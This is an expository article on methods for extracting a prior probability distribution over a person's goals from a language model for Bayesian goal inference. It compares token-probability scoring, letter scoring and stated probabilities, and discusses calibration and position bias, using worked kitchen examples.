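# Getting a usable probability distribution over a person's possible goals from a language model

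## What a prior over goals is, and what makes one usable

Goal inference is the task of working out what a person is trying to achieve from what they do. Behaviour alone rarely identifies the goal, because the same movement can serve many goals. Most formal treatments therefore combine how well each possible goal explains the behaviour with the goal prior, which is how probable that goal was before anyone saw the behaviour. Large language models are a natural source for this prior, since their training text describes at length what people want in everyday situations. But someone has to choose a method for extracting the probabilities, and different methods can give different probabilities from the same model.

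### Goal inference by Bayes' rule

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, wrote the calculation in a form that much later work shares:

P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of a goal given the actions. The right side is the likelihood, which is the probability of those actions if the person had that goal, multiplied by the prior. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we divide each candidate goal's product by the total for all the candidates to make the results sum to one.

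Suppose a person enters a kitchen at 7 a.m. and wants either to make coffee (prior probability 0.6) or to take medication (0.4). The person reaches for a glass, which someone making coffee would do with probability 0.2 and someone taking medication with probability 0.7.

| Candidate goal | Prior | Likelihood of reaching for a glass | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make coffee | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
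| Take medication | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.70 |

Coffee had the higher prior, but the reach made medication more probable. If the prior for coffee had been 0.9, coffee would still have been more probable after the same reach, at 0.72. With equal priors, the probability of medication would have been 0.78.

In inverse planning, the likelihoods come from a planner, a program that takes a goal and a situation and computes actions that reach the goal at low cost. The observer runs the planner for each candidate goal and checks how probable the observed actions would be under that goal. Baker and colleagues assumed a noisy planner, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the negative of the expected cost of reaching the goal by way of that action and β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. Walking straight past the coffee machine therefore makes coffee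 a less probable goal without ruling it out. Baker and colleagues showed people animated dots moving through mazes towards marked goals and compared people's ratings of each goal with the models' posteriors. The form of the prior affected the fit. The best model let the dot change its goal midway in two of the three experiments, and allowed subgoals on the way to a fixed goal in the third.

Language models can also help with the likelihood. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses one to approximate the probability of an action given a goal and a belief. The prior, P(goal | situation), is separate and has to be estimated without looking at the actions.

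### Priors without a language model

Researchers have usually given every goal the same probability. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) includes a prior over goals in its definition of the problem, but sets it equal for all goals in every test. In one test, set in a kitchen, the possible goals were preparing breakfast, lunch and dinner. With equal priors, dinner is as probable as breakfast even at seven in the morning.

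Eleven years later, *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition* (Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2021) observed that virtually no goal-recognition method used a prior in practice, although most had a place for one. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) used uniform priors over sets of three to twenty goals. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) also used a uniform prior, even though its system contained a language model, which scored what the person said. A uniform prior is still the baseline in *HINT-Blimp* (2026), which describes a robotic airship that infers human intent.

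Equal priors depend on how the designer lists the goals, so they are less neutral than they look. If the list contains only coffee and medication, each gets a probability of one half. If the designer splits medication into tablets and cough syrup, medication's total probability rises to two thirds, even though nothing about the person has changed.

A more informative rule makes nearer goals more probable. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, built a system that reads a description of a game show in which a contestant crosses an obstacle course towards one of three trophies. A language model only translates the description into code; a planner and Bayes' rule do the inference. The prior is

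P(goal | situation) ∝ 1 / C(goal)

where C is the cost of the shortest plan that reaches the goal. In one of their scenarios the gold trophy lies 5 steps east of the contestant, the silver 3 steps south, and the bronze 5 steps west of the silver. If each step costs one and moves follow the compass directions, the costs are 5, 3 and 8, and the priors come to about 0.30 for gold, 0.51 for silver and 0.19 for bronze.

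NIPE's posteriors correlated at 0.93 with average human ratings. This result supports the system as a whole in a game where the trophies differ mainly in how hard they are to reach, but it is weak evidence about how well the distance rule works elsewhere. If the coffee machine is two steps from the kitchen door and the medicine cupboard is four, the rule assigns two thirds to coffee and one third to medication at any hour. Ying and colleagues also warned that a language model asked directly for the contestant's goal might favour gold over silver because gold is usually worth more. That would be a bias in their game, but in a real home it helps to know what people tend to value, and a distance rule lacks that knowledge.

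If there is a record of past behaviour, one can estimate the prior by counting how often each goal was pursued. Gusmão and colleagues did this with an agent's earlier episodes, and *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) includes a comparison system whose prior comes from how often the same agent visited each goal. Counting works for a known person with a short, fixed list of goals. It gives no prior for a guest on the first morning, and it soon fails when goals are free descriptions. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) notes that Bayesian approaches typically consider a finite set of goals or simple symbolic ones. One exception is GOOD, an earlier system described in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), which keeps a posterior over unlimited natural-language goals and updates it from dialogue. Nobody has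 counts for "warm some milk without waking the baby", but a language model gives some probability to almost any sentence.

### Getting numbers out of a language model

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The probability of a longer text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. Suppose the text so far is "At 7 a.m. she went into the kitchen to", and the model gives "make" a probability of 0.3 and "coffee" a probability of 0.2 after "make". The phrase "make coffee" then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Products over long texts become tiny, so programs instead add the logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities. In this example, they add −1.20 and −1.61 to get −2.81.

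Software generates text by picking one token at a time from these distributions. A setting called the sampling temperature, T, controls how random the choice is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, these stay the same at T = 1, become 0.69 and 0.31 at T = 0.5, and become 0.55 and 0.45 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. A temperature other than 1 therefore changes any distribution estimated by sampling.

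A base model is trained only to predict text. The assistants that most people use have also gone through preference fine-tuning, which trains a model to produce answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Preference fine-tuning can sharpen the model's distributions, moving probability towards options that were already the most probable.

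There are three main ways to get a goal prior from such a model:

- A string score is the probability that the model gives to one exact wording of a goal, computed from its token log-probabilities.
- A stated probability is a number that the model writes when a prompt asks how probable a goal is.
- A sampling frequency is the share of repeated answers that name a goal, so that if 58 of 100 answers name coffee, coffee gets 0.58.

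Much of the evidence about these methods comes from a neighbouring field, the use of language models to predict how groups of people answer surveys. The match is not exact, because survey questions have fixed options and researchers can read the probability of the letter "A" or "B" instead of scoring a whole description, as Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) do in *Speak vs. Know*. Sampling methods also vary. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) describes earlier work that estimated distributions by repeated prompting, while *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes a variant where the model writes 30 draws in a single answer. Those draws are not independent, because the model conditions each one on the ones before it.

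### Conditions for a usable prior

For its numbers to serve as P(goal | situation), a method has to meet several conditions.

- It must give one number per goal, whatever the wording. Bayes' rule needs the probability that the person wants to make coffee. A string score is the probability of a phrase, and "make coffee", "brew a cup" and "get some caffeine" may split between them what the goal deserves.
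- The numbers must sum to one over the set of goals. Rescaling them is easy, and Bayes' rule cancels any factor common to all goals in any case. The difficulty is that rescaling assumes a complete list without overlaps. If the person actually came in to feed the cat, coffee and medication will still share the whole probability.
- No possible goal may stand at zero. A prior of zero makes the product zero whatever the person does next, even if they open the pill bottle. Gusmão and colleagues avoided this by adding a small constant k to every count, so that a goal's prior is (k + its count) / (k × number of goals + total count). After ten mornings of coffee and none of medication, k = 1 gives 11/12 and 1/12.
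- The numbers should stay put under rewording. "A person enters the kitchen at 7 a.m." and "At seven in the morning, someone walks into the kitchen" describe one situation, and there is one right prior for it. The order in which a prompt lists the goals should make no difference either.
- The numbers should agree with how often people have each goal. A prior of 0.01 for coffee and 0.99 for medication could meet every condition above and still be badly wrong.

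Whether a prior matches observed frequencies depends on whose frequencies are used. The natural standard for a stranger is the share of people in a similar situation who want coffee, but if someone has lived in the house for years, their own history is a better guide. A language model given only the hour and the room can at best estimate the share among people in a similar situation.

### Coherence, calibration and divergence

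A model's probabilities are coherent if they are consistent with each other under the rules of probability. A model that gives 0.6 to "make coffee" and 0.5 to "make a drink" is incoherent, since everyone who makes coffee makes a drink. Checking coherence requires no data about people, so the test is easy to run, but it is weak because coherent probabilities can still be wrong.

Calibration is agreement between probabilities and frequencies: things given 70% turn out true 70% of the time. The common measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, set out as follows. Take the model's most probable answer in each case and call its probability the confidence. Sort the cases into bins of similar confidence, and in each bin compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were correct. Then average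 the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

A prior can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still make large errors. Suppose 90% of early risers want coffee in half the homes on a street, and 30% do in the other half. A prior that gives every early riser a 0.6 probability of wanting coffee is perfectly calibrated over the whole street, but it is off by 0.3 in each home.

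Comparing whole distributions, situation by situation, catches this. The simplest measure is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Another is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For distributions P and Q, let M be their average. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(g) log₂ (P(g) / M(g))

and the sum runs over the goals g. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no goal in common, and it stays finite when one of them contains a zero. Between a true spread of 0.6 and 0.4 and a model's 0.9 and 0.1, the total variation distance is 0.3 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence about 0.09.

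### Two targets that are easy to confuse

A probability written next to a goal can mean the chance that the goal is the correct answer or the share of people who have it. A goal prior needs the share of people, but most research on calibration has concerned the chance of being correct.

A model's confidence that an answer is the most common one can differ greatly from the share of people who give that answer. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) uses a dataset, named after the quiz show *Family Feud*, that records how many of 100 respondents gave each answer. For one question, 49 said magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards. A model could be 95% sure that magazines is the top answer, and be right, but 95% is nearly double the share of respondents who said magazines.

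The same mistake reverses the conclusion in the kitchen example. A model asked what people usually want there at 7 a.m. might justifiably answer "coffee" with 95% confidence. If a programmer then uses 0.95 as the prior in Bayes' rule instead of 0.6, the probability that the person wants coffee after reaching for a glass comes out as 0.84 when it should be 0.30.

Baan and colleagues showed this conflict on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged how one sentence bears on another, with items chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed. They constructed an oracle that outputs exactly the human distribution for each item. Scored against the majority answer, the oracle had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned for the task. The oracle scored badly because its top answer always matches the majority, but its confidence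 is lower wherever people disagree. Baan and colleagues then adjusted RoBERTa's outputs with a fitted temperature. Its ECE against the majority answer fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average total variation distance from the human distribution only fell from 0.26 to 0.22.

The problem comes from using the majority's goal as the label. Calibration is still a fair test of a goal prior if we score the prior against individuals' goals. Suppose 60 of 100 people in the kitchen want coffee, and the prior gives coffee a probability of 0.6. If we compare that prediction with what each person wanted, it is right 60 times in 100 and its ECE is zero. If we compare it with the majority's goal instead, its ECE rises to 0.4, because the prediction is right every time but has a confidence of only 0.6.

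*Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) uses the spread of human answers as its standard and has a model abstain when its own distribution is far from the crowd's. Measuring that spread requires answers from many people in the same situation, and Baan and colleagues point out that most datasets do not have enough judgements per item. The shortage is probably worse for goals, because many annotators can judge the same sentence, while a person in a kitchen supplies only one goal at a time.

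## The case for reading the model's token probabilities

Reading a language model's token probabilities is the most direct way to get a prior over a person's goals, and the main argument for it rests on how pretraining works. For each token of the training text, the model receives a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability it gave that token. Suppose 60% of the texts that begin in a certain way continue with "coffee" and 40% with "tea". A model that gives coffee a probability of q and tea 1 − q has an average penalty of −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.6. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule. Pretraining therefore pushes token probabilities towards the frequencies in the text, but it puts no comparable pressure on the numbers a model writes when asked for a probability.

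Token probabilities also have practical advantages. The same prompt gives the same distribution each time, apart from small rounding differences, and one run of the model is enough. Estimating a probability of 0.6 from 100 sampled answers would give a standard error of about 0.05. The difference matters more for rare goals. A string score gives a goal with a probability of 0.001 that value directly, whereas 100 sampled answers will miss the goal about nine times in ten, and a count of zero becomes a prior of zero unless someone corrects it.

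All of this concerns frequencies in text. People may not write about goals as often as they have them, and we can't tell whether they do from any property of the training penalty.

### Is a direct reading more accurate than asking?

Much of the support for direct reading goes back to *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023). Hu and Levy ran four experiments on six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from the GPT-3 family. In the simplest experiment, the direct method measured the probability of the true last word, "wings", after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large". The alternative put the same words inside a question about which word was most likely to come next, and measured the probability of "wings" as the answer. If a model could report its own distribution perfectly, both methods would give the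 same number. The other experiments used pairs of sentences, such as one about an archer releasing an arrow and one about an archer releasing an interview, or a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. In the grammar experiments, the model answered questions with "Yes" or "No", or with "1" or "2".

The direct method nearly always gave the best results, and the two kinds of measurement correlated less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded only that a model's failure to answer a question about language does not prove that it lacks the knowledge. Researchers still cite the result when they choose token probabilities, as in *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026).

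Hu and Levy's experiments are weaker support for a goal prior than they may seem. They never asked a model to write down a probability. Even when they asked it a question, they read the token probabilities of the answer. They also scored the model against the correct word or sentence, so the experiments do not test whether the probabilities match how often different people do different things.

In larger models, reading probabilities directly is no longer reliably more accurate than asking the model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on pairs of sentences. Direct reading was more accurate in models below 70 billion parameters, but asking was more accurate from 70 billion upwards. The two methods often chose different sentences, with a Cohen's kappa of only about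 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's answers predicted its own string probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found direct probabilities less accurate than prompting in almost every model and setting, on a task that tests implications such as inferring "not all" from "some".

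The most useful of these tests for our purposes is in Pasternak's (2026) *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*. It used 17 models and 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in emphasis, such as "Lucy only SWAM yesterday" and "Lucy only swam YESTERDAY", where the context makes one of them right. String probabilities beat chance in every model and beat prompting in the small ones. In the larger Gemma 4 models, however, asking the model to choose between sentences A and B was far more accurate, reaching 95.3% in the best case. Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely produce emphasis marks unprompted, so the marks disturb the string probabilities whatever the sentence means. When Pasternak replaced capitals and bold type with random symbols, string probabilities lost more accuracy than the A/B choice did.

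Token probabilities can also misjudge how common a goal is, because they depend on its wording. "Prepare a caffeinated hot beverage" will get a low score because few people write that way, even if many want coffee. So the claim that reading token probabilities directly is generally more accurate no longer holds for large models. The argument from the training penalty is still valid, but it only supports using these probabilities to measure how likely the model is to write something.

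### Scoring a written goal

To compute string scores for a list of goals, we write a prompt that stops where the goal would begin, such as "At 7 a.m. she went into the kitchen to". A program appends each goal description in turn, reads the model's probability for each token in the description, and multiplies these probabilities. The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

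| Description | Token probabilities | Product | Average log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| make coffee | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.060 | −1.41 |
| make a cup of coffee | 0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.95, 0.6 | 0.0086 | −0.95 |
| take her medication | 0.05, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.0015 | −2.17 |

If the list contains "make coffee" and "take her medication", normalization gives coffee a prior of 0.98. If the designer writes "make a cup of coffee" instead, coffee gets 0.85, even though the person and the situation are the same.

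Longer descriptions score lower because each extra token multiplies the score by a number below one. Part of this penalty is correct, because "make coffee for her sister" is a narrower goal than "make coffee" and fewer people can have it. But "make a cup of coffee" is the same goal as "make coffee", and its extra words lower the score too. Surface-form competition, in which different wordings of one goal split its probability, is a further problem that remains even when all the descriptions have the same length.

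The product of the token probabilities for "make coffee" covers every text that starts with those words, including "make coffee for her sister". To score "make coffee" alone, the program has to include the probability of the full stop in the product. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) faced the same problem when reading models' numerical choices in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*. They counted "2" as an answer only if the next token ended the text, since the probability of "2" would otherwise include that of "20".

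The usual remedy for length is to divide the total log-probability by the number of tokens, n:

score = (1/n) × Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

This removes the automatic penalty, but the prior still depends on the wording. In the table, the longer wording for coffee now scores higher than the shorter one, because "of" is almost certain after "a cup" and raises the average. If we turn the averages back into positive numbers and normalize them against medication, coffee gets 0.68 with the short wording and 0.77 with the long one.

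Averaging also makes the score depend on how the model's vocabulary splits words into tokens. Suppose "take ibuprofen" has a total probability of 0.001 however it is split. If "ibuprofen" is a single token, the description has two tokens and its average corresponds to 0.001^(1/2), or about 0.03. If "ibuprofen" is split into three tokens, the description has four and its average corresponds to 0.001^(1/4), or about 0.18.

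Averaging log-probabilities over tokens flattens the prior even when all the descriptions are the same length. Dividing every log-probability by the number of tokens, n, has the same effect as a temperature of n. For example, two four-token goals whose string probabilities normalize to 0.9 and 0.1 come out at 0.63 and 0.37 after averaging. A per-token average can be a sensible way to rank descriptions of different lengths, but Bayes' rule requires a probability, and the average is not the probability of anything.

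### Scoring a letter instead

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, rejected the raw product of token probabilities for a robot planner because it was too sensitive to length. Their system, KnowNo, handles instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter. A language model first writes four different candidate actions. The program labels them A to D, adds "E) an option not listed here", and asks the model which is correct. It then reads the next-token probability of each letter. Each option is scored by one token, so the length of its description no longer affects the score directly.

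KnowNo's options are robot actions, though choosing between the plastic and the metal bowl comes close to inferring what the person wants. Ren and colleagues did not trust the raw letter probabilities, so they collected 400 scenarios, labelled the right option in each, and set a threshold using a statistical method called conformal prediction. The options above the threshold include the right one at a rate the user chooses in advance, and the robot asks for help when more than one option passes. KnowNo needed 10 to 24% less human help than the baselines. But conformal prediction guarantees the chosen rate however inaccurate the letter probabilities are, so KnowNo's success is not evidence that they would make a good prior.

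Hu and Levy's result doesn't support letter scoring either. Their questions had options numbered 1 and 2, which work the same way as lettered options, and they generally did worse than direct reading. Such questions have done better with the larger models tested by Song and colleagues and by Pasternak.

Asking which option is correct also pushes the probabilities towards the chance that each option is right, instead of the share of people it applies to. Rewording the question to ask about a random person may not be enough. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) told GPT-4.1 to flip a coin and found that it put a probability of about 1.0 on "heads". For a die, it put 0.96 on "4", and specifying a fair die only reduced this to 0.92. The token probabilities, even when read exactly, were a very bad estimate of the chance of rolling a four. GPT-4.1 is an assistant, and fine-tuning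 may account for some of this sharpness.

### Bias towards letters and positions

Labelling the options with letters introduces its own bias. A model may give extra probability to the token "A" because that token is common in text (token bias), or to the last option because of its place in the list (position bias). *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) attributes the problem mainly to the letter tokens, with position having a smaller and less regular effect. It also introduces PriDe, a correction that estimates a model's bias towards each letter and separates it from the rest of the prediction. The favoured letter varies. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided D, while the system in *PageRecall* (2026) chose D in 22 of 50 questions.

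Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured how much accuracy changes when the correct answer is always A, always B, always C or always D. On English exam questions without worked examples, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. With five worked examples in the prompt, the gap grew to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and shrank to 2.2 for GPT-5.2. Models that reasoned at length before answering showed almost no position bias.

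These figures probably understate the problem for goal priors. Li and colleagues counted right answers in generated text, which would miss a bias that lowers the probability of the right letter from 0.95 to 0.80, because the answer stays the same. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a test by Tamba in which position bias was detectable only in models with roughly 60 to 95% accuracy, because near-perfect scores hid it above that range. Questions about a person's goals rarely have one clear answer, and a prior uses the whole distribution, so a shift in the probabilities distorts the prior even when the top letter doesn't change.

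The standard correction is to ask the question several times with the options in different positions. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) sets out a version for four options. The program rotates the list so that each option stands once in each position, reads the log-probability of its letter each time, and adds up the four readings. To see why this works, suppose that the log-probability of option o in rotation r is

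s(o) + b(position of o) + c(r)

where s(o) is the part due to the option's content, b is the bias towards a position and its letter, and c(r) is a constant that makes the probabilities in that rotation sum to one. Over k rotations, every option collects the same b terms and the same c terms. The totals then differ only by k × s(o), and the bias has cancelled.

For example, suppose the unbiased prior is 0.6 for coffee and 0.4 for medication, and the model gives the letter A twice the weight it should.

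| Reading | Coffee | Medication |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee listed as A | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Medication listed as A | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Log-probabilities averaged, then normalized | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Log-probabilities summed, then normalized | 0.69 | 0.31 |

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* uses only the option with the highest total, so a sum works as well as an average. For a prior, we have to divide the total by the number of rotations, since otherwise the correction itself sharpens the distribution. The position bias cancels exactly only if it is the same whichever goals occupy the positions. Rotating k options takes k runs of the model, or 5 for KnowNo's five options. Trying every order would take k! runs (*GYROval*, 2026), or 120 for the same list.

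Another weakness is that the first token may not be a letter. A model might begin with "The" or with a space. To handle this, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* counts each letter with and without a leading space, and Song and colleagues ended their prompts with "My answer is". *Bits or permutations?* also cites a comparison in which the first-token letter and the written answer sometimes disagreed. When they did, the written answer was more robust to reordering.

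### What goal-inference systems read

Some goal-inference systems already use token probabilities, but mostly to compute the likelihood in Bayes' rule. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents 600 two-choice questions about a person looking for objects in a simulated home, and a system called BIP-ALM that answers them. The system converts video and text into a symbolic description of the home and the person's actions. For each hypothesis about the person's goal and where they believe things are, it prompts a small language model with the state and that goal and belief. It gets the probability of each observed action from the model's output logits, the raw scores that become token probabilities, and multiplies these probabilities across the actions.

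BIP-ALM, using a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, answered 73.3% of the goal questions correctly. GPT-4V, a much larger model answering directly, got 34.7% right, and people got 88.5%. Jin and colleagues' general formula includes a prior, P(g), but the ratio they use to compare two hypotheses leaves it out, which amounts to giving both goals the same prior.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates more of the process by having GPT-4o propose the possible goals and beliefs and then estimate each probability that the calculation needs. The prompts describe, for example, a person's goal, belief and action, and end with two options, "A) Likely" and "B) Unlikely". The natural estimate is the probability the model gives to the letter A, although the paper does not spell out this step. The prompts cover observations, beliefs, actions and utterances, but not how probable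 a goal was beforehand, even though that probability, P(g), appears in the formulas.

A probability read from AutoToM's prompt would also mean something different from BIP-ALM's. It is the probability that the action counts as likely, and for actions the prompt includes an instruction to count anything possible but uncertain as likely. In the kitchen example, the likelihoods of reaching for a glass were 0.2 for coffee and 0.7 for medication. A model could reasonably answer "Likely" with near certainty for both, and the reach would then no longer help distinguish the two goals. AutoToM still answered 75.5% of the MMToM-QA questions correctly, compared with 44.0% for GPT-4o alone.

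These results are good evidence for reading likelihoods from token probabilities, but not for reading priors that way. A likelihood comparison scores the same string, such as "walk towards the kitchen", after two different goals, so much of the effect of its length and odd phrasing cancels out of the ratio. A prior comparison scores two different strings after the same situation, so the effects of their length and phrasing remain.

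### Access to the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its full distribution, but commercial providers have been reducing access for years. Hu and Levy reported that OpenAI stopped providing log-probabilities for arbitrary tokens from one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper. *GYROval*, from September 2026, says that commercial services rarely provide option probabilities.

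Some models still provide log-probabilities. Montero-Porras and colleagues needed such models for a study from October 2026, and they used four from OpenAI (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4) and three open-weight ones (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B). They used no Claude or Gemini models.

Commercial services also limit what they return. Toney-Wails and Wails found in 2025 that OpenAI and DeepSeek gave log-probabilities for at most the 20 most probable tokens at each position, and only along the answer the model produced. If the model writes "make coffee", the service may show that "take" was an alternative first token, but not how probable "her medication" would have been after it. Users of such a service therefore cannot compute string scores for a fixed list of goals. They can still use letter scoring, since a handful of letters can fit among the top tokens.

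The cut-off especially weakens the argument about rare goals. If the least probable token on the returned list has a probability of 0.002, a letter missing from the list could have a probability of 0.001 or one in a billion. Toney-Wails and Wails assigned the missing probability to a single "other" token, which makes the probabilities sum to one but does not divide the missing probability among the missing options. Montero-Porras and colleagues requested the top five tokens and added up the probabilities of the valid answers among them. They excluded cases with a total below 0.90 from any analysis that needed the whole distribution. For a goal prior, such a test would tend to exclude cases with many plausible goals.

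Reasoning models raise a deeper difficulty. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the probability of the final letter is conditional on that reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so she probably wants coffee", the letter for coffee will get a probability near one, however unsure the model was at the start. The probability we want is an average over all the reasoning texts the model might have written:

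P(letter | prompt) = Σ P(reasoning | prompt) × P(letter | prompt, reasoning)

Suppose 70% of these reasoning texts favour coffee and lead the model to give coffee's letter a probability of 0.99, while the other 30% favour medication and lead it to give coffee's letter 0.01. The average is about 0.70, but any single reading will be either 0.99 or 0.01. Nobody can add up every possible reasoning text, so we can only estimate the average by sampling many of them, which is inexact and takes more computation. Montero-Porras and colleagues avoided the problem by switching reasoning off in the OpenAI models. This restores a one-step reading but gives up the long reasoning that nearly removed position bias in the tests by Li and colleagues.

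## The case for asking the model to state probabilities

A stated probability avoids several problems with token probabilities. The prompt describes the situation and the candidate goals, the model writes something like "60%", and a program extracts the number. Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) defend this approach in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, arguing that a token probability expresses uncertainty about the next token, whereas a written probability can estimate the likelihood of the event itself. In the kitchen example, "make coffee" and "make a cup of coffee" had very different string scores. A model asked about each could answer 60% both times, because the length of the description no longer affects the calculation.

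A model can also reason before stating a probability and still express its uncertainty. For example, it can conclude that the person probably wants coffee, then write that 60 people in 100 would want it. It can compare all the candidate goals before giving any number. The method works with any service that returns text. Nafar and colleagues used it on Claude and Gemini models, among others.

The argument from the training penalty doesn't apply to probabilities the model states when asked, so the case for using them has to rest on tests of how good they are.

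### Writing the prompt

A prompt for the kitchen example could read:

> A person walks into their kitchen at 7 a.m. on a weekday. Imagine 100 different people in this situation. How many of them went in mainly to (a) make coffee, (b) take medication, (c) feed the cat, (d) do something else? First think briefly about what people do in the morning. Then write one whole number for each option. The numbers must add up to 100.

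The word "mainly" keeps the goals apart, since many people take their medication while the coffee brews. The designer could also ask for a percentage or for odds:

| Question | Example answer | Prior for coffee |
|---|---|---|
| What is the probability that this person wants to make coffee? | 60% | 0.60 |
| What are the odds that this person wants coffee as against medication? | 3 to 2 | 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.60 |
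| Of 100 people in this situation, how many want to make coffee? | 60 | 0.60 |
| What does this person want, and how sure are you? | Coffee, 95% | None |

The last question asks how confident the model is in its answer, so it does not produce a prior. That confidence may not track the evidence for the answer very well. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) studied four models that do not reason before answering. Their stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether they would later stand by an answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right.

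Asking for "the probability that this person wants to make coffee" is better, but a model could still treat it as a question about confidence. Asking about 100 people makes that less likely.

Odds are useful for longer lists, since the model only has to compare each goal with one reference goal. Suppose it gives odds of 3 to 2 for coffee over medication and 12 to 1 for coffee over feeding the cat. If coffee has a weight of 1, medication has a weight of 2/3 and feeding the cat has 1/12. Dividing each weight by the total of 1.75 gives priors of about 0.57, 0.38 and 0.05.

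The program can ask for all the goals in one answer or send a separate query for each. A single answer takes fewer queries, but the model writes the numbers in order, and each one depends on those before it. If it starts by giving coffee 70%, only 30% remains for the other goals. Nafar and colleagues compared the two methods on probabilities other than those of goals, and separate queries gave better results in seven of eight models. Each of their separate queries still described the possible answers. The equivalent for goals is to list every candidate in each prompt and ask for the probability of one. The program then has to normalize the probabilities if they don't sum to one.

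Having a model reason before it states a probability seems to matter less than one might expect. When Nafar and colleagues told the models to give only the probability, the overall results did not change. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than comparable models without built-in reasoning.

Reasoning makes the answer vary from run to run. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Asking for the number again after the same reasoning therefore helps little. The whole query has to start afresh, as in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), which asks for each probability five times in a separate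 context and averages the answers. Nafar and colleagues found that five repetitions made no meaningful difference, but they used a sampling temperature of 0.1, at which a model gives nearly the same answer every time.

Repeating one prompt can't remove an error that the prompt itself causes, so the designer has to average over different wordings and list orders. If the model gives coffee 0.66 when it is listed first and 0.54 when it is listed second, the average is 0.60. An ordinary average of priors that each sum to one also sums to one, and it gives a goal a probability above zero if any of the answers did.

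### Goal-inference systems that ask for numbers

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a system in which a language model can supply every input to Bayes' rule. The model lists hypotheses about what a person wants and gives each a prior. At every step, it estimates how probable each possible action would be under each hypothesis. A program then multiplies these probabilities and normalizes the results.

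In the main test, a person called Bob walks through a series of rooms with a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant. He passes the Chinese restaurant, walks on until he sees that the Japanese one is closed, then goes back and eats Chinese food. The natural conclusion is that he prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses, including this one. The prompt asked it to make them "as mutually exclusive as possible" and to give "a likelihood for the probability of each hypothesis". It didn't specify whether the number should be a degree of confidence or a share of people.

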